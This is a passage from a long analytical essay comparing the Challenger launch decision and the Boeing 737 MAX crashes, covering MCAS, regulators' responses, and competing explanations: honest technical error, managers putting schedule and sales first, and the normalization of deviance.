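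Repeated activations were worse than a single one because incomplete corrections add up. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 2 degrees, the aircraft is left half a degree out of trim. After four rounds the error is 2 degrees, and the pilot has to pull much harder to keep the nose up. When investigators simulated two activations with no correction, the column became too heavy to move.

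The Lion Air crew fought MCAS for about six minutes and asked air traffic control to let them return to Jakarta. According to the business-school case study *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023), the final descent began at 5,000 feet, 11 minutes after takeoff. The aircraft hit the sea at about 400 miles an hour.

Cutting power to the stabiliser would have stopped MCAS, as it had the day before. The Indonesian investigators listed the crew's handling of the emergency among the causes. Cranfield University quotes their finding that the pilots had trouble with manual flying, checklists and communication, and that the same weaknesses had appeared in training. The investigators also blamed the number of alerts, MCAS's repeated activations and distracting radio calls. The captain of the previous flight had left the continuous shaking of the control column out of his log entry,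 so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about it.

The pilots' mistakes therefore matter, but they do not justify Boeing's assumption about how airline crews in general would behave. The National Transportation Safety Board compared the two fatal flights with the one that landed safely the day before the first crash. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

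### Flying on while Boeing worked on a fix

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, warning that the fault could lead to "possible impact with terrain". Both documents listed possible symptoms and told pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure, but neither named MCAS.

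FAA staff had named MCAS in a draft of the directive, but the agency took the name out. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator in 2019, later said that an unfamiliar name might have led pilots to start troubleshooting MCAS when they needed to stop the stabiliser. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, thought the directive was clearly inadequate. She argued that an MCAS failure did not look like an ordinary runaway stabiliser, that the long list of symptoms did not help pilots tell the two apart, and that the FAA should have required training.

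Airlines wanted to know more, so Boeing sent them a description of MCAS on 10 November. Most MAX pilots had not heard of it before. Later that month, Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines pilots. Sterman and Quinn recount that Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice president, predicted the software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The Boeing officials said they were considering limiting MCAS to one activation. They rejected the idea that one failure could defeat the system, because they counted a trained pilot as part of the system. A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots had not even known MCAS was on the aircraft.

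The FAA also saw the directive as a temporary measure until Boeing changed the software, which it expected by July 2019. An FAA analysis in December forecast more crashes if MCAS stayed as it was, but the agency let the MAX keep flying. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later said that learning about the single sensor and the redesign had not seriously concerned him, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene. Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft, bringing the worldwide fleet to 387.

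The case for waiting to ground the MAX was that the crash investigation was unfinished, the FAA had issued a directive telling pilots what to do, and a crew had used the same procedure to save the aircraft the day before it crashed. But an off-duty pilot had helped that crew, so their success was weak evidence that two pilots on their own would cope, even after reading the directive.

In January 2019 the FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS. In a draft report dated 8 February, the agency found no violation of its regulations, but it never finished the report. Boeing, meanwhile, proposed that pilots should only have to read material about MCAS. The FAA doubted this would be enough, but agreed to evaluate the idea in simulators on 13 March.

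### The grounding and the redesign

By 12 March, two days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA said its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". As on the eve of Challenger's launch, the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to stop. The FAA was waiting for data showing the aircraft was unsafe, although two new MAXs had crashed within five months.

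The data came the next morning, when Boeing compared the paths of the two flights on a call with Bahrami and pointed out their similarities. Boeing also told him that investigators had found a part in the Ethiopian wreckage showing that the flaps were retracted, as they had to be for MCAS to act. Bahrami told the acting administrator that they had to ground the fleet. The FAA did so at 3 p.m. on 13 March, the day it had planned to try out Boeing's training proposal. Sterman and Quinn attribute the order to President Trump, under pressure from foreign governments, airlines, pilots, the public and the victims' families. Bahrami's account explains why FAA officials changed their minds but does not rule out pressure from above.

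Boeing had expected the repair to take about six weeks, but it was still unfinished a year later. In January 2020 the flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the updated software, although the same software had worked in simulators. In April Boeing said it also had to fix a separate fault, unrelated to MCAS, that could cause a runaway stabiliser.

The final version of MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree too much. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The FAA also required MAX pilots to train in a simulator. Dickson signed the order allowing the aircraft back into service on 18 November 2020.

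## The view that experts made honest technical errors

The most charitable explanation of both disasters is that the people responsible studied the problem, concluded that the system was safe, and were wrong. For Challenger, the fullest defence of this view is a chapter in Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring's NASA history of Marshall. *The Challenger Accident* argues that the Rogers Commission oversimplified events by dismissing the testimony of Marshall's engineers and managers. For the MAX, the best support comes from Indonesia's crash investigators, who found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong but "consistent with current industry guidelines", as DW reported.

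### Marshall's defence

Marshall's managers said they had good evidence that the booster joint worked. Seven complete motors had fired on the test stand before the shuttle first flew, and none had leaked. The leaks had occurred in pressure tests, which resembled a launch less closely than test firings did. Alex McCool, who ran Marshall's structures and propulsion laboratory, later said that because of the good results "no one really took it with seriousness".

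In 1980 a NASA committee reviewing the propulsion system worried about leaks and joint rotation. It asked for tests that pushed the joint to failure and for motor firings at 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA did not carry out this programme before the first flight. Marshall and Thiokol replied that faulty instruments had exaggerated the joint's movement and that shims and bigger O-rings would help, and the committee accepted this answer. George Hardy, who had managed the booster project, later thought the motor tests had been too few and too mild compared with those for the Saturn rockets. Marshall had saved money by testing whole motors instead of their parts, but it was already committed to one joint design when it ran those tests.

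People at headquarters shared this confidence. Michael Weeks, who signed the 1983 waiver, said they had regarded the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

Marshall was also working on a better joint. In 1982 NASA chose a lighter booster case with a steel lip that stopped the joint from opening, and in July 1985 Marshall ordered 72 ordinary steel segments with the same lip. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers ignored the problem. They seem to have thought they could correct the joint over the next couple of years while the shuttle kept flying.

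In 1985 Thiokol built a computer model called ORING to predict how badly hot gas could damage the O-rings. The results encouraged engineers because they suggested that a burn-through was improbable. But the model relied on data from earlier flights and tests, none of which had ended in disaster. As Dunar and Waring point out, it could only show that there was no proof of a hazard. Engineers could in good faith mistake that for proof of safety.

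The experts could also have made an honest mistake in the teleconference before the Challenger launch, when both sides mixed up two kinds of joint. Cold made damage to the field joints more likely, while damage to the nozzle joints depended on the pressure of the leak check. Combining the data for the two joints hid both patterns, and the argument narrowed to one cold flight and one warm one. A chart of the field joints alone would have shown damage on all four flights below 63°F, but on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

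Marshall's managers also denied hiding the problem, with some justification. Propulsion staff at headquarters held monthly reviews of the joints, and one of their engineers visited Marshall in July 1985 to hear about the burned nozzle rings. The August briefing reported that 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints had eroded, as had 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. But Marshall apparently told Thiokol to delete from the conclusions a sentence saying that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Its managers did not believe the sentence, because rings had also burned in warm weather. Marshall may therefore have acted in good faith, but the deletion kept headquarters from learning about the danger of cold, which mattered at the launch five months later.

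Dunar and Waring think such silences came from confidence in the joint rather than a conspiracy. They rely partly on interviews with managers after the accident, when the managers had good reason to stress their sincerity. However, test reports and review papers from before the accident show the same confidence.

### Whether better communication would have stopped the launch

The House Committee on Science and Technology had less sympathy for Marshall but also thought the main failure was technical. It found no evidence that middle managers had suppressed information they considered significant, and it doubted that telling their superiors about the teleconference would have stopped the launch.

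Thiokol's managers had recommended in writing that the launch go ahead. The committee saw no reason to think Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, would have overruled both them and Marshall because Thiokol's engineers disagreed about the O-rings. It based this on his response to the ice that covered parts of the pad on the morning of the launch. Managers at Rockwell, the orbiter's contractor, refused to give an unqualified approval to launch, and Aldrich, who knew this, went ahead on the advice of NASA's own technical managers. The comparison is useful but inexact, because Rockwell said it could not predict what the ice would do, whereas Thiokol's engineers had described a specific failure and proposed a minimum temperature.

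The committee also thought the engineers' warning was less persuasive at the time than it later seemed. NASA had tried to launch the previous shuttle flight when the temperature was in the low 40s, and some of Challenger's earlier launch attempts had taken place below 53 degrees. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's motor project director, said that nobody had discussed temperature during those Challenger attempts, and he could not explain why. Roger Boisjoly said no one had expected such cold weather to return before they fixed the joint. The engineers' earlier silence makes the 53-degree limit look improvised, but it is weaker evidence against the warning itself, because the forecast for 28 January was much colder.

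Testimony from Jesse Moore, who was in charge of shuttle flights at headquarters, complicates the committee's conclusion. Weeks had told him about the August 1985 briefing but had not shown him the document. Moore said he would have set up a team of experts to reassess the joint if he had read it. He was speaking after the accident and did not say he would have grounded the fleet. Still, such a team might have noticed the effect of temperature, so poor communication may have contributed to the poor technical judgment.

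The committee did not regard the errors as purely technical either. It found that NASA and Thiokol had time to replace the joint before the accident, and that meeting schedules and cutting costs had taken priority over safety.

### Nine factors in the Lion Air crash

Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, identified nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash and, as World of Aviation noted, listed them in chronological order. Cranfield University quotes one of the KNKT's investigators, Nurcahyo Utomo, as saying that the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent. That is a stronger claim than the KNKT's own definition of a contributing factor supports. If Utomo was right, Boeing's mistakes were fatal only in combination with other people's.

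KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes many of those other mistakes. The replacement sensor fitted in Denpasar read about 21 degrees too high. The engineer who installed it said it had passed its test, but he had not recorded the readings, and the photographs he offered as proof were of another aircraft. The US safety board and Boeing later ran the same test on a deliberately misaligned sensor, and the test detected the fault.

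The captain's report to the airline that night was as incomplete as his log entry. The duty manager therefore treated the problem as a routine fault, although under Indonesian rules the flight was a serious incident that required an investigation. The airline's safety department did not process the report until office hours the next day, after Flight 610 had left.

On that flight, the captain kept control by using the trim switches to reverse MCAS's movements of the stabiliser. He then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer, whose training records noted difficulty with aircraft handling, did not trim enough. He was eventually pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force while the aircraft continued to descend. Meanwhile, after the crew reported a flight control problem, air traffic controllers had given them eight heading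 changes. The crew had not declared an emergency, so the controllers did not give them priority.

KNKT also traced how Boeing's safety analysis went wrong. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. That rating did not require the more detailed analyses engineers use to work out what could happen if a single part failed, which were the checks most likely to expose the misjudgment. Boeing's simulator tests for the rating used only the smaller stabiliser movement of the original design and did not include a failed sensor.

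The rating also determined how reliable the sensor had to be. The maximum allowed probability was one in 100,000 for a major failure and one in 10 million for a hazardous one. Boeing reported 25 false stall warnings on 737s in more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of angle-of-attack sensor failures. That rate, about one per 10 million hours, easily met the standard for a major failure and was close to the limit for a hazardous one.

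KNKT calculated a much higher failure rate, about one per million hours, based on the Lion Air crash and the MAX's few flight hours. One event is a poor basis for an estimate, and Boeing could not have made this one before the crash. The older record suggests that engineers who accepted the rating could reasonably have accepted a single sensor too, so their more serious mistake was the rating.

The Indonesian report attributed the Lion Air crash to nine factors, but not everyone thought this made Boeing less to blame. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, said the report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to catch it.

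### Could better pilots have saved the aircraft?

The argument about pilots became an international dispute when Ethiopia issued its final report on the second crash in December 2022. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) published its own comments because Ethiopia's investigators had left them out of the report, and it published more objections in January (NTSB, 2023). The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in an interview that the investigators had not adequately examined the crew's performance (*NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report*, The Jakarta Post, 2023). France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, made the same criticism.

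The US and French agencies also disagreed with the Ethiopians about why the sensor failed. They thought all the evidence pointed to a bird strike, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. A bird strike would do little to excuse the design of MCAS, since birds are an ordinary hazard for aircraft.

The NTSB said that correct use of the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane", as quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The Ethiopian crew had an advantage over the Lion Air crew because Boeing and the FAA had since issued instructions for dealing with the fault. The Lion Air captain had also held the aircraft level for several minutes by trimming it properly, even though he did not know about MCAS.

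Guzzetti, who had strongly criticised Boeing in 2019, called the Ethiopian report "deeply flawed" and accused the investigators of trying to hide failings by the crew and the airline. He still accepted that Boeing was responsible for the crashes. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose sister died on the Ethiopian flight, worried that arguments about the crew would make people doubt the main cause.

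Critics of the pilot-error argument reply that a design has to suit the pilots who will fly it. Even the Lion Air crew that landed safely, with an off-duty pilot helping, took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds and went through 12 MCAS activations before using the cut-off switches. KNKT thought it was unreasonable to expect pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser, because MCAS kept stopping and starting while other alarms distracted them. Boeing had also assumed pilots would remember the procedure from earlier training, but those moving to the MAX did not practise it again. Better training might have helped, but Boeing had argued that pilots needed no training on MCAS.

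KNKT also pointed out that safety assessments count pilots as a safeguard against failures but leave out human error. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to prevent a crash needs some idea of how often they will fail. It cannot judge this from a skilled crew's ability to recover, because an airliner has to be safe with less skilled crews too. KNKT wrote, "The aircraft design should not have allowed this situation."

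This is compatible with the NTSB's own finding that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The Ethiopian pilots could have made mistakes that better pilots would have avoided, and Boeing could still have been wrong to depend on the crew's response.

### Dissent that managers heard and set aside

Honest error explains a good deal. Nobody at the August 1985 briefing, including the people from Thiokol, recommended grounding the shuttle, and they probably did not all secretly expect a disaster. Honest error explains much less about how managers treated engineers who turned out to be right.

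Leon Ray, the Marshall engineer who had criticised the joint since 1977, did not complain of being silenced and told investigators that he felt free to telephone anyone at Marshall and had often done so. In 1982 the centre's management accepted that he had been right about the second O-ring, but his side does not seem to have gained influence as a result. Jerry Peoples, who also briefed managers on the O-rings, recalled that they listened politely and sometimes seemed "bored". Ben Powers, another engineer, said that after being "turned down over and over" he and his colleagues had accepted that the design would not change.

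Marshall's managers could answer that they had deferred to Thiokol's greater expertise. William Lucas, the centre's director, said Marshall was "not able to assess the details" of the company's work. Such deference was reasonable on many technical questions, but here Thiokol was judging its own design. And when Thiokol's engineers objected on 27 January, Marshall's managers were confident enough to challenge them.

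Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, later said the decision to keep flying after a nozzle ring had burned through may have been a "fatal error" of engineering judgment. But he also told the House Committee on Science and Technology that NASA had recognised a design deficiency, failed to fix it and "rationalized why it was safe". Rationalising differs from an honest mistake that can lead engineers to approve a joint, because it affects how they treat evidence that they were mistaken.

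Boeing's handling of the slow test pilot raises a similar doubt. Engineers who had never seen a slow response could honestly have assumed that a four-second response was normal, but Boeing kept calling it typical after one of its own pilots had taken much longer.

Unbiased errors should sometimes lead to too much caution, yet the important ones in both cases favoured carrying on. Part of the explanation is that investigators look for mistakes that contributed to a crash, and excessive caution rarely causes one. But that does not explain why Marshall's managers applied different standards to the evidence about the O-rings. They may have been sincere throughout, but they took comfort from a computer model that could hardly have revealed a danger, then rejected a warning about the cold because the engineers could not quantify it.

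## The view that managers knowingly put schedule and sales before safety

A harsher explanation of both disasters, usually called amoral calculation, is that managers understood the danger and accepted it to avoid losing time, money or a customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this explanation for Challenger, but some of the engineers who opposed the launch came to believe something close to it, and the House Transportation Committee described Boeing in similar terms.

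The accusation is that managers knew about a defect, believed it could kill people, and accepted the risk for the sake of schedule or sales. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a manager may know that a seal leaks but think the leak is harmless, or may badly want to avoid a delay without knowing of any danger.

### The Rogers Commission's verdict on managers

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch Challenger "flawed" and said it rested on "incomplete and sometimes misleading information". It criticised Marshall for compromising safety by waiving launch constraints, and for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. Its harshest finding was that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

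There is good evidence that Marshall gave its superiors a misleading picture. After the accident Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, reviewed the reports his office had received. A readiness review in 1984 had included some figures on O-ring erosion. One in early 1985 only referred back to that analysis, and later ones just mentioned that erosion had recurred and was not a concern. Marshall also did not classify the erosion as an anomaly, so it never filed the formal reports that would have reached Aldrich after each flight. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, testified that he had told "everyone" about the problem and that the review records would show it. The Commission found this disturbing, because those records had not conveyed how serious the problem was.

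Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not reported the argument of 27 January. Kutyna said that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy answered that his own manager had been in the meeting and that he had told William Lucas, Marshall's director. Lucas said he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. He admitted hearing on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had first recommended waiting for 53 degrees, but Thiokol's signed approval had satisfied him.

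The evidence about Thiokol's motive is more mixed. Robert Lund, its vice president for engineering, said Marshall had never reacted to him that way before. Jerald Mason, the senior executive who told Lund to put on his management hat, said Marshall's comments had made little difference to him and had probably affected junior engineers more than managers. Both men remembered a calm discussion of a technical question that somebody had to settle. Marshall's managers seem to have been ready to accept a firm refusal. Early that evening Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, had told his superior that they should not launch if Thiokol kept objecting.

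The Commission therefore seems to have inferred the commercial motive from the circumstances, mainly from how quickly Thiokol gave way once Marshall objected. The inference is plausible, because Mason and Lund had an obvious interest in denying such a motive and people often accommodate an important customer without realizing it.

### Boisjoly and McDonald after the accident

When Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist, testified in February 1986, he said management had been under a lot of pressure and had made "a very tough decision" that he disagreed with. He did not dispute management's right to overrule him. He was much harsher later, calling the private discussion in Utah an "unethical decision-making forum resulting from intense customer intimidation". His testimony was closer to the event, but he still worked for Thiokol when he gave it, so it is hard to say which account better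 reflects what he thought that night.

Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's motor project, interrupted NASA officials during a Commission hearing to give his own account of the teleconference. In a 2009 book with James Hansen, he blamed the accident on pressure to meet the launch schedule. He also accused NASA officials of pressing Thiokol to agree to the launch and then trying to cover this up.

After the accident, Thiokol took Boisjoly off space work and in effect demoted McDonald. Boisjoly angered the company's management by telling the Commission about these changes. On 16 May 1986, Thiokol's top executives met the two engineers and blamed them for the bad publicity. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, and one warned that if he wrecked the company, the colleague's children would end up on his doorstep. He suffered from depression, insomnia and severe headaches. He also brought two lawsuits against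 Thiokol, which courts dismissed. After leaving the company, he started a forensic engineering firm and lectured on ethics. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its Award for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility.

McDonald did better, largely because members of Congress introduced a resolution that threatened Thiokol's federal contracts. The company reversed his demotion, made him a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the booster motors. The shuttle used the new design from 1988 until its last flight in 2011. Even so, resentment of his testimony held back his career at Thiokol through the 1990s.

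Thiokol's treatment of the two men is evidence that it put its reputation ahead of candour after the accident. It is much weaker evidence of what Mason and Lund believed the night before the launch, but it does suggest that engineers at Thiokol had reason to fear the consequences of embarrassing the company.

### Boeing's "culture of concealment"

The House Transportation Committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and gave these main examples. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. It also had not told airlines or the FAA that the alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft, or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in the simulator.

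The alert is the clearest example. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 and missed the fault, then found it in August 2017 and complained to its supplier. It prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. The supplier wrongly believed that Boeing had told its customers. Boeing gave Lion Air a flight manual, dated 16 August 2018, that explained how the alert was meant to work but did not mention that it was broken on Lion Air's aircraft. By the time of the crash in October 2018, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

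Boeing's best defence is that it did not consider the alert critical to safety. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, agreed that safety rules did not require one, but said Boeing had to supply a working alert once it was part of the approved design. Boeing concealed the fault, but apparently thought it was minor. When a committee member asked whether Boeing had disciplined anyone over it, the company replied that its priority was to return the MAX to service and that it would consider accountability afterwards.

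The slow simulator response was potentially far more serious. The committee called Boeing's failure to share it "inconceivable and inexcusable", though it accepted that no rule required Boeing to do so. Boeing replied that it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about pilots, and that only the crashes had shown that the risk was greater than it had thought. The committee pointed out that Boeing's own test had contradicted those assumptions in 2012.

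Of the three examples, Boeing's silence about MCAS has the clearest commercial motive, because the 2013 minutes record worries about certification and training. "Concealment" fairly describes how Boeing treated pilots, but it is a less fair description of the company's dealings with the FAA, which knew that MCAS existed.

### Mark Forkner and the price of simulator training

Boeing had a large financial incentive to avoid simulator training for MAX pilots. Under a contract signed in December 2011, it had to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

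Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". This objective affected at least one decision about safety equipment. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes the aircraft's speed as a check on the measured speed. Boeing already used one on its 787. Managers rejected it for the MAX because of its cost and because it might have led to a simulator training requirement. In July 2014, two years before the FAA ruled on the question, Boeing announced that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course.

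Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, defended this position enthusiastically. In February 2015 he warned the programme's leaders that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers because there were not enough simulators. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it thought pilots could finish in about two hours. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award the next month. In March 2017 Forkner wrote that Boeing "will not allow" a simulator requirement and would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to impose one. That summer he persuaded one airline not to train its pilots in simulators. In December he boasted to a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$."

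A jury later acquitted Forkner of fraud, but his messages are strong evidence that he saw training as a cost to fight. They do not mention a dangerous fault in MCAS, so they cannot show that he knowingly risked lives to save money.

Some critics see the messages as typical of what Boeing had become. Many of them trace the change to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft manufacturer. Harry Stonecipher, who came from that company and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant Boeing to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". The economist William Lazonick calculated that between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $17.4 billion on dividends and $43.1 billion on buying back shares. He argued that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. Current and former employees made similar complaints to the committee. These accounts help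 explain why cost mattered so much at Boeing, but they don't show what any particular manager knew about MCAS.

### What managers knew, believed and accepted

The first claim, that managers knew of a defect, is easy to support for Challenger. Mulloy had signed the waivers, and senior people at headquarters had attended the August 1985 briefing on the joints. At Boeing the knowledge was more scattered, and Teal, by his own account, approved MCAS without knowing its main weaknesses. He told the committee that he had relied on the advice of engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. His ignorance may be a failing in a chief engineer, but he could not have knowingly accepted those risks.

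The second claim is harder to establish. NASA's official list of critical parts gave the loss of the crew as the effect of a failed joint, and Boeing's documents used the word "catastrophic" for a slow response to MCAS. Both describe how bad a failure would be, but not how likely it was. The Rogers Commission concluded that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appeared to believe that the O-ring risk was critical. They thought the usual leak check left ample margin. This finding makes it hard to cite the Commission as proof of amoral calculation, because the Commission accepted that the managers were wrong about the danger even though it blamed them for how they behaved.

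For the MAX, the second claim becomes much stronger after the Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018, when nobody at Boeing could still regard an MCAS failure as purely theoretical. Yet on 30 January 2019, Boeing wrote to the FAA arguing that pilots should only have to read about MCAS. It said its reasons for leaving the system out of the training manual were still valid, and that adding MCAS did "not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". Boeing was defending the assumption that pilots could cope with an MCAS failure, which the crash had just called into question. It may have done so cynically, to save money, or because it still sincerely believed this.

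The third claim, that managers accepted a known danger for gain, requires the same person to have had both the knowledge and the motive. In the MAX case, they mostly belonged to different people. The engineers who asked about faulty sensors were not negotiating with airlines, and Forkner did not discuss faulty sensors in his messages about money. Teal comes closer to having had both. Boeing gave him restricted stock options in 2016 in recognition of his work in keeping to schedule, but he said he did not know about the worst features of MCAS.

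One exchange at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, comes closer to openly weighing profit against safety. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, emailed the head of the 737 programme, Scott Campbell, about exhausted workers and poor quality control. He wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he was reluctant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met five weeks later, Pierson told Campbell that the military would have stopped production over problems like these. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production. If Pierson remembered the conversation correctly, Campbell's answer is damning, but it concerned workmanship in the factory, not the design of MCAS.

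### Why risk a disaster that would cost more than delay?

Anyone who attributes the decisions to amoral calculation also has to explain why the managers calculated so badly. A purely selfish organisation should go ahead only if the cost of a disaster, multiplied by its probability, is less than the cost of delay. If a disaster would cost 100 times as much as a delay, the chance of disaster would have to be below 1 in 100.

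Waiting would probably have done little harm in either case. In the first call on 27 January, Thiokol thought NASA should delay the next day's launch until noon or the afternoon. A 53-degree limit might have meant a longer wait, and Mulloy feared a much longer one. But the launch killed seven people and destroyed an orbiter, and the shuttle did not fly again until 1988.

The most Boeing stood to lose under the Southwest clause was about the price of four aircraft. This estimate uses Lion Air's 2011 order, which was valued at $22 billion for 230 aircraft, most of them MAXs, or about $96 million each. In early 2020, during the grounding, Boeing had about 400 MAXs that it could not deliver. The comparison understates what Boeing had to gain, because Southwest was only one customer and simulator training would have made the MAX less attractive to others. Still, it is hard to see how Boeing could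 have expected to gain overall if it had anticipated a crash.

The simplest answer is that the managers thought a disaster was very unlikely. Their calculation may then have been rational but based on a bad estimate, which makes this explanation closer to honest error. It still differs from honest error in how the managers reached the estimate. A manager who wants to launch can ask for proof of danger and accept much weaker evidence of safety, without ever deciding that a few deaths are acceptable.

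Another answer is that an organisation's interests differ from those of the people who work for it. Someone who asks for a delay immediately faces an angry customer or a missed target. Boeing rewarded people for meeting the schedule and avoiding simulator training years before the cost of the crashes became apparent. A manager could therefore benefit from a decision that was terrible for the company, particularly if he expected any accident to happen after he had moved to another job.

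Managers who did not expect anyone to die could still have been reckless, and seriously to blame, if they had commercial reasons not to look closely at a warning. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that they foresaw the deaths and went ahead anyway.

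## The view that danger came to seem normal

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan argued that managers did not expect a disaster because they had learned, flight by flight, to treat a real danger as routine, not because they were reckless. Engineers and managers found something wrong with the booster joint, studied it, judged it tolerable, and then used that judgment as the standard for the next fault. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and it did not require anyone to break a rule or knowingly gamble with lives.

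### Why Vaughan gave up the idea of misconduct

Vaughan had expected to find wrongdoing at NASA. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she recalled that in 1986 she was writing a book comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. She wanted to add a case of misconduct by an organisation not run for profit, and NASA seemed to provide one.

Most of Diane Vaughan's evidence came from the National Archives, where the Rogers Commission had deposited its records. She read NASA documents from a collection of more than 122,000 pages, and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people they interviewed had never testified to the Commission. She also did her own interviews, but waited to see the five most important NASA managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask them questions the Commission had not.

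In the 13th month of the project, Vaughan examined three of the most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report. She concluded that all three actions had followed NASA's rules, and she abandoned her hypothesis. At NASA, a waiver of a launch constraint was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception. The commissioners had taken "waiving" a constraint to mean ignoring it.

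The phrase "acceptable risk" had misled people in a similar way. Richard Feynman was astonished to see it on charts for the boosters, and compared the flights to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle, and a 1981 NASA document that explained it. NASA assumed that an experimental vehicle would always carry some risk, and engineers had to decide before each launch whether they could accept the remaining risk.

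These findings are good evidence against secret rule-breaking, but they do not show that the decisions were sound. Vaughan's claim that nobody broke any rules is also too strong. Marshall never reported the 1985 launch constraint to Level II, although NASA's rules required it to. She describes a constraint as a demand for extra review, much as Lawrence Mulloy did, but the formal definition was stricter.

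### How accepted damage became the next baseline

Vaughan found that decisions about the joint kept repeating the same five steps:

1. Engineers saw a signal of possible danger, such as a burned O-ring.
2. NASA officially acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

A safe return then became part of the evidence for the next review. The designers had originally counted any burn on an O-ring as a fault. After shuttles returned safely with burned rings, engineers replaced that standard with a limit on burn depth. They could now approve a flight by showing that the expected burn was within the limit, without explaining how to keep gas away from the ring.

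NASA kept its limit on burn depth for field joints after the cold flight of January 1985, although that limit was of little use in judging whether gas would get past a ring. It also kept the limit after finding a nozzle ring that had burned far beyond the supposed maximum. On the night before Challenger's launch, Jerald Mason took comfort from tests of how much erosion a ring could withstand. He was judging the new danger against damage that NASA had already accepted.

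Engineers have to revise their expectations when a new machine flies, so a changing standard is not always a sign of trouble. It was dangerous in the shuttle's case because, as Vaughan describes it, the people responsible for the boosters knew that the boosters were working but did not understand why.

She also thought the warnings were harder to recognise at the time than they look now. Engineers would make a repair after a damaged flight, and several undamaged flights would follow. Some faults seemed to have causes that were unlikely to recur, and once damage became common, it no longer attracted much attention. This describes the early flights better than the later ones, because by late 1985 the signals were no longer very mixed. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of O-ring erosion on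 14 of the 24 missions before Challenger, including nine of the last ten.

### The culture of production and structural secrecy

The cycle continued for years, and nobody outside the booster group stopped it. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) attributes its persistence to what she calls the culture of production. NASA expected its staff to meet the rigorous technical standards of the Apollo moon programme, keep to the cost and schedule it had promised Congress, and follow a growing number of procedures. Engineers had numbers to support each approval, a long halt for tests would have been expensive, and following every procedure reassured them that their answer was right.

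Engineers had the same outlook as managers, because their profession had taught them to expect compromises between safety, cost and schedule. A manager in the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints, where "we were just eroding O-rings." If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware.

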